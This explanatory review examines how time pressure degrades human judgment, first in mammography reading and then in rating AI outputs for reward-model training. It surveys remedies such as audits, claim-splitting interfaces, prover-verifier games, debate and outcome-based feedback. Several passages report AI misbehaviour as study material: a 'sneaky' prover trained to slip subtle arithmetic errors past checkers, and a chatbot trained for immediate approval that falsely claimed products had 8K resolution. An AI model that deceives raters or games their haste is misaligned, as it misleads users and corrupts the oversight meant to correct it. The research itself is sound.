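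*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to study longer stretches of work. It counted a cancer as missed if it came to light within three years of screening. As readers worked through 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, they didn't miss a larger share of cancers, but their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The recall rate rose again after a break, and more after a long break than a short one.

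These results support the objection that unlimited time can produce more false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between those two recall rates is 28,400 women, and the extra recalls did not improve detection. But the slower pace at the start of a session may not have caused the extra recalls, since readers may have needed less evidence to recall someone at that point.

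The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases and choose their own breaks. They cite an airport study in which baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, and stop when they liked, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. People who control their breaks can stop when they feel tired, so this doesn't show that forced long sessions are safe. It also doesn't settle whether readers should take a break after four colon scans, which take far longer to read and for which detection did fall during the day.

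### A second reader

In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 women in England, double reading found more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer women. Of the 7,055 cancers, 627 (8.9%) were spotted only by the second reader. First readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women. Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised this to 6.19%, but a third reader or a group settled the disagreements, and the final rate was 4.08%.

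How a screening centre settles disagreements between readers seems to matter. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader found 82 more cancers among 99,013 screens, but false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000.

A second reader takes a lot of staff time. By the English figures, it takes about 1,280 second readings to find each additional cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues measured an average of 69 seconds per reading in the same programme, which makes about 25 hours of work per additional cancer, not counting time spent on disagreements. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because a first reader who knows that someone else will check may take less care.

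Double reading works because two radiologists often miss different cancers, while hurried raters may all make the same mistake. In the earlier example, A was polished but empty and B was plain but sound, and a rater with one minute chose B 10% of the time. Two such raters would both choose A 80% of the time, and those pairs would never reach a third rater. If a rater with 15 minutes settled the disagreements, B would be chosen 16% of the time, and each pair would take an average of 4.8 minutes of rater time. A single rater given 4.8 minutes would choose B 49% of the time.

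### Letting AI decide which cases get more time

Triage means sorting cases by how much attention they need. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI triage system in the German breast screening programme. The system tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, but it raised an alert about a highly suspicious mammogram only if the radiologist had first judged it normal. Radiologists who used the system spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 99 seconds on those classed as highly suspicious and 30 seconds on the rest.

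In a study of 461,818 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar. The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the system, and some used it mainly for mammograms tagged normal. The researchers adjusted the figures for this, but some bias may remain.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from a better use of time, because the researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI to see whether difficult mammograms got more time with it. The alerts probably also helped by showing radiologists where to look again. After an alert, radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of 2,233 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found with AI support.

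A randomised trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read cases with a risk score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that this approach caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both gave the all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists also had 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Here too, the AI both sorted the cases and helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the staffing rule.

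Triage can also direct attention away from a case that needs it. Radiologists in the German study found 45 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, and they may have missed others. They detected 13 cancers per 100,000 of these mammograms with AI support and 23 per 100,000 without it. The normal tag may have made them less careful, but the gap could be due to chance, and they recalled slightly more of these women with AI support (1.2%) than without it (1.1%).

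The risk is greater for AI outputs if the triage system learns from hurried ratings. A reward model trained on one-minute ratings of A and B would predict that 90% of raters prefer A. A developer who spent less time on pairs with confident predictions would then give this pair little attention. The German system had less of this problem because its training data included biopsy results and the outcomes of later screenings. A triage system for AI outputs would likewise need some labels from careful checks, which should include a random sample of the "easy" pairs.

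### Many quick ratings or a few slow ones?

Fifteen hours is enough time for 900 one-minute ratings or 60 fifteen-minute ones. If every rating compares A with B, about 93 of the 900 quick ratings favour B, compared with about 48 of the 60 slow ones. The quick ratings give a more precise estimate but rank A and B wrongly, putting B's reward score 2.2 points below A's with a margin of error of 0.2. The slow ones put it 1.3 points above, with a margin of 0.6.

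Quick ratings would outnumber slow ones if a developer pooled them, so the developer needs to analyze the slow ratings separately or give them much more weight.

Quick ratings are the better choice for many other pairs. The table uses the same model as before, with k at five minutes.

| Pair | Correct after 1 minute | Correct after 15 minutes | Better use of 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, where the polished output is worse | 10% | 79% | 60 slow ratings |
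| One output leads by one point on the surface and two in depth | 99% | Almost 100% | 900 quick ratings |
| Both outputs are equally polished and differ only in depth | 63% | 83% | 900 quick ratings |

When the better-looking output is also the better one, the extra 14 minutes per rating add almost nothing. When the outputs look equally good, quick raters make many mistakes, but the mistakes don't favour any visible feature. If each rating covers a different pair, quick ratings give 570 correct labels and 330 wrong ones, a surplus of 240, while slow ratings give 50 correct and 10 wrong, a surplus of 40. A reward model can average out the random errors, and it learns from 900 questions instead of 60.

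The right mix therefore depends on how often polish misleads raters, which a developer can't learn from quick ratings alone but can estimate with a slow audit. The developer would take a random sample of pairs that already have a quick rating and give them to people with enough time and access to sources, without showing them the first choice. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose the auditors disagree with 12 of 60 quick ratings and prefer the plainer output in ten of those cases. If haste added only noise, and neither kind of output were better overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

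Auditing adds relatively little time to a large project. For example, 20,000 one-minute ratings take 333 hours. Adding 200 audits of 15 minutes each would take another 50 hours, or 15% more. Auditors can raise false alarms, so a developer should ask them to show evidence for each fault they report.

### Pay, timers and the right to decline

Several rules could directly reduce the time pressure on raters. Some have been part of experiments with AI outputs, but none of those experiments is a full test.

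| Rule | Closest evidence with AI outputs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay without a limit per item | Workers' accounts of being rushed by other pay rules | A comparison of accuracy under different pay rules |
| No timer | People solving puzzles followed less flawed advice without a timer when they saw the advice first | A test with raters who compare answers |
| Slow audit | Researchers rechecked crowdworkers' error labels and found that a confident tone hid mistakes | Random variation in the crowdworkers' time |
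| "Not enough time" as an answer | Raters say they already skip tasks for this reason | A measure of whether skipping improves the ratings |

Hourly pay makes the cost of careful work visible. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey of data workers, a one-minute rating costs 25 cents and a 15-minute rating costs $3.75. For a specialist at $300 an hour, the same ratings cost $5 and $75. Some raters may also take longer than they need. Instead of bringing back a timer, a developer could audit ratings to check whether the extra time improves them.

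Removing a timer lets raters check more but doesn't ensure that they do, since the habit of rushing can persist and people miss errors even without a deadline.

Letting raters answer "not enough time" would direct the extra minutes to the pairs that need them. Suppose one-minute raters choose between two outputs only when they are at least 80% sure. In the model, they would decline to judge A and B 79% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the polished output were also two points better in depth. If raters with 15 minutes took over the declined cases, B would win 62% of the time instead of 10%. About a fifth of the quick raters would still confidently choose A.

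This calculation assumes that raters know how little they can learn in a minute, and overconfident raters would decline too rarely. The best real-world parallel is the English hospital's decision unit for uncertain emergency cases, which seems to have reduced both kinds of error. Declining would have to pay raters as much as giving a verdict for the same minute of work, and declined items would have to go to someone with more time.

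## Which interfaces and rating tasks help a hurried judge?

A rating design can help a hurried judge by making depth quality quicker to check or surface quality less visible. A developer can also correct the ratings afterwards. Researchers have measured some benefit from each approach, but mostly without a time limit and on outputs from models that had not been trained to persuade.

The earlier model shows what each approach could achieve. Raters have one minute to choose between A, which is polished but empty, and B, which is plain but better. The last column covers all pairs in which one output is one point ahead in surface quality and in which depth varies as raters expect.

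| Design | Raters who pick B | Accuracy across all such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 77% |
| Checking is twice as fast | 25% | 78% |
| Checking is five times as fast | 50% | 82% |
| Half the difference in polish is hidden | 38% | 74% |
| All the difference in polish is hidden | 74% | 60% |

Hiding polish helps B most but lowers accuracy overall, because polish has some value in this model and a hurried rater has little else to judge by. If polish had no value to users, hiding it would not lower accuracy. Faster checking improves both columns, but it has to be much faster to make a large difference.

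### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two long answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the question and links similar claims in the two answers, so raters can see where the answers differ.

In a test with 160 people, each participant compared five pairs of answers using DxHF and five using an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, but each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who weren't always fully certain, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

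If errors are random, the number of ratings needed to determine which output in a pair is better is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of correct ratings. By that measure, one rating with DxHF can replace about two ordinary ones, so DxHF saves time overall, despite taking longer per rating, if an ordinary rating takes more than about 18 seconds.

However, the "correct" choices came from earlier crowdworkers, who may have shared a preference for polish. The researchers left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words and excluded participants who took less than ten seconds per response, so the test provides little evidence about padded answers or the most hurried raters. The answers also didn't come from models trained to persuade. Splitting an answer makes a false figure easier to find, but doesn't help the judge recognise that it is false.

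An AI-written critique can go further by pointing out a suspected fault. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) developed models for this. A rater who needs five minutes on average to find the false figure has only an 18% chance of finding it in one minute. If a critic flags it 60% of the time and the rater can then confirm it within the minute, that chance rises to 67%. But a rater without time to confirm a critique has to take it on trust, even when the critic has invented the fault.

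### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the model itself to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean that a person can find the errors, which makes the output checkable.

When a model was rewarded only for correct solutions, it solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before this training.

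The alternative was a training game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then train a new verifier on a mix that includes these solutions and repeat the process. Ideally, the final verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one that a similar model could write.

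The sneaky solutions became subtler as training went on. In one example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons and gives a cost of $100 each. The correct answer is three gallons and $75 each. Everything after that step follows logically, so a reader who doesn't redo the division will probably accept the answer.

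In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions almost 16,000 times, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training and were correct much more often. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by keeping its reasoning separate from the proof it shows people.

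The test with deliberately misleading solutions was much weaker. Ten people had one minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so either tiredness or subtler errors in the solutions could explain the decline.

The method also needs problems with known answers and a verifier of a suitable size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The method may also help less with factual claims than with school maths, where a reader can find every error on the page.

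### Debate, and help that misleads

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, so a hurried judge also hears the case against the more polished answer. According to Kirchner and colleagues' summary, the results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates written by people didn't make time-limited judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models trained only to be persuasive still helped non-expert judges.

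Khan and colleagues' result is encouraging because the arguments were optimised to persuade. However, these studies mainly used questions about a fictional story, and debaters could support their answers with verified quotes. A debater who can't misquote the source has fewer ways to mislead than one arguing about medicine or law.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, object that such studies often compare debate with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts that adviser scores 50%. Real AI systems are usually right, so a useful method has to beat accepting the AI's answer. In their test with 192 people and an older OpenAI model, the model alone scored 75%. People scored 69% when they could chat with the model and 73% when they also saw one argument for each option.

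Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with an AI system did better than either the system alone or unaided people. On factual questions, people were most accurate when they didn't talk to the system. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 human messages, and the others averaged 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI.

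This strategy can do better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, which gives about 55 correct answers. An AI system gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, they get about 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right, without finding a single flaw in the AI's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the person knows.

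The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. For the same study's questions about stories too long to finish within the five-minute limit, the number of messages had no clear link with accuracy.

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had plenty of time. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half of them also got six AI-written questions to guide that research.

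| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Research with AI guidance | 73% |
| Research without guidance | 74% |
| GPT-4's own answers | 75% |

Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, yet on average they did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. Their confidence in the AI's answers rose after the research even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Several participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI.

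The guidance may have failed because the model that made the mistake also generated the suggestions for what to check. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. A critique written by the system under review could have the same weakness. The experiment shows that 20 more minutes can be of little use to a person who doesn't know what to look for. It doesn't show that stronger methods or expert judges would fail too, and GPT-4 wasn't trained to make its answers persuasive.

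### Making polish less visible

A separate score for factual errors prompts raters to look for them, but polish can still influence what they find. In the experiment on assertive and cautious wording, crowdworkers who were asked to mark errors still missed more of them in the assertive answers.

A rubric is more likely to help hurried raters if it contains the facts they would otherwise have to look up. They can check "Does the answer give a dose of 500 mg?" in seconds, but "Is the dose correct?" still requires them to look up the right dose. Whoever writes the rubric has to look up those facts instead.

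An interface could also show both answers as plain text, or rewrite them to the same length and tone. DxHF partly does this by turning each answer into a list of short sentences, but it keeps the original text on screen, and its test didn't isolate the effect of plain presentation. Rewriting also risks changing the facts. GPT-4 occasionally added or changed words when it split answers into claims, although Shi and colleagues say this didn't significantly affect the comparison.

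People can also be asked to commit to a view before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked it less. In the alien-medicine puzzles, people with a timer followed flawed advice less often when they answered first, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and their average accuracy barely rose. The flawed advice wasn't written to be persuasive.

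Asking judges to record their own view before they see the AI's answer helps only if they know enough to form one. Recchia and colleagues' participants also estimated how likely each option was before they saw GPT-4's answer, but on average their estimates were close to a coin toss, so they had little reason to reject the AI's answer when it was wrong.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

Some faults appear only after a person acts on an answer, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In the main example, a customer has to ask the chatbot which products meet a requirement, for example which televisions have 8K resolution, because the customer can't see this directly. Under ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the conversation straight away. Under RLHS, a language model first simulates the purchase and reveals whether the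 product meets the requirement.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They scored a purchase as −1 if it didn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 if it did, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
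| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which was better. This evidence is stronger than most because one of the chatbots had been trained to win immediate approval and people judged the results. In one example, that chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

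But the training ratings came from another language model, not from people, and the researchers didn't measure how much time the method would add to a human rating. The method also addresses missing information more than haste, since the customers couldn't have discovered the false claim by reading the conversation for longer. Simulated outcomes could also be wrong, though Liang and colleagues argue that such errors needn't encourage deception, provided that the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulation.

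### Adjusting ratings after collection

Statistical style control tries to remove the effect of a surface feature from ratings that already exist. For length, a developer can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(L_A - L_B)\big)$$

A developer can correct for length by estimating each answer's score together with how much raters appear to favour length, then ranking the answers by score alone. This takes raters no extra time, but it also removes credit for any real benefit of a longer answer. Training on the adjusted scores can shift the bias elsewhere, as when a penalty for long answers made a model more overconfident.

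A more basic problem is that choices alone don't reveal why people made them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a developer can't separate an answer's true quality, the rater's attention and a default preference using only the share of raters who chose each option. For example, the log-odds of choosing A might equal attention times A's true lead, plus a default preference for A. With attention at one half, three different situations would then produce the same choices.

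| A's true lead over B | Default preference for A | A chosen now | A chosen if attention doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | +1 | 73% | 73% |
| −2 | +2 | 73% | 50% |

In the last row, A is the worse answer, but a reader can't tell this from the current ratings. Longer checks would help distinguish the three cases if they increased attention without changing the default preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also finds that when attention is low, the information in each rating grows with the square of attention, so doubling attention makes a rating about four times as informative.

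Another approach is to give less weight to ratings that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) has an AI judge estimate the probability p that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, then sets the rating's weight to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-p)}}$$

where θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half and s is how sharply it falls. This can overcome a biased majority. If three biased choices each get a weight of 0.1 and one sound choice gets 0.9, the sound choice outweighs the others by 0.9 to 0.3.

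The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with equal weights answered less than 2% of test questions correctly. The weighted version answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% for the model before training.

The gain depended heavily on the AI judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for biases where the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, but by at most one point where it did so less than 55% of the time. The method would therefore do little to correct a bias towards polished answers if the judge shared that bias. The simulated raters weren't under time pressure, and the biased answers weren't optimised to persuade people.

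Weighting raters by their apparent reliability could strengthen a bias they share. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and gives the most weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. One-minute raters mostly agree on the wrong output when they compare A and B, so if nearly all raters are rushed, the method could rate them as reliable and give their wrong choice extra weight.

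Discarding uncertain ratings can also make a reward model less accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of RLHF, labels from less confident raters were less useful than others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Researchers on the project agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and on about 95% when they discussed them. Discussion might reveal faults that raters missed, but higher agreement doesn't prove that their judgment is right.

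### When a quick choice is not a sure one

Some methods use response times to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option. They assume that people choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close. In the drift-diffusion model, with choices for A counted as +1 and choices for B as −1, the average rate at which evidence builds up for A is

$$v = a \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

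where a is the amount of evidence a person wants before deciding. If a is the same for every choice, faster and more consistent choices imply a stronger preference.

A deadline can break this assumption by lowering the threshold, a. In the earlier example, where v is 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cut the favoured option's share of choices from 88% to 73% and the average decision time from 0.76 units to 0.23. A developer who still assumes a threshold of 1 would calculate a preference of 0.46/0.23, or 2, which is double the true value even though the choices have become less consistent.

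If the deadline lowers the threshold equally for everyone and every item, the estimates all grow by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can go wrong when only some ratings are rushed, because the rushed ones count for too much, or when depth takes longer to judge than polish. In the earlier example, a hurried person picked the polished output after one minute, while an unhurried one picked the better output after seven. If speed alone determines the estimated strength of a choice, the mistaken choice looks seven times as strong as the correct one.

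Response times help when the assumption holds. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found the best option more reliably with response times than with choices alone. The paper warns that crowdworkers' response times may be unreliable because their attention varies. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) also got more accurate reward estimates in a test with AI-generated images, but it simulated both the choices and the response times using a fixed threshold.

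*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks choices by speed only within a group of comparable ratings, such as those from one person or one session, to avoid comparing a fast rater with a slow one. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data as a standard reward model to perform equally well. The test on language data used agreement between raters instead of speed.

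A developer could extend this method by comparing only choices made under the same time limit. That would account for differences between deadlines, but the fastest choices within a group might still be the ones where polish was most obvious. None of these three studies tested response times on answers optimised to persuade.

Developers also treat fast answers as a sign of carelessness. Shi and colleagues excluded people who answered in under ten seconds, while a method based on response times could treat the same answers as the strongest preferences in the dataset. To tell which interpretation is right, a developer also needs to know how long the rater was allowed and whether they could have checked the answer in that time.
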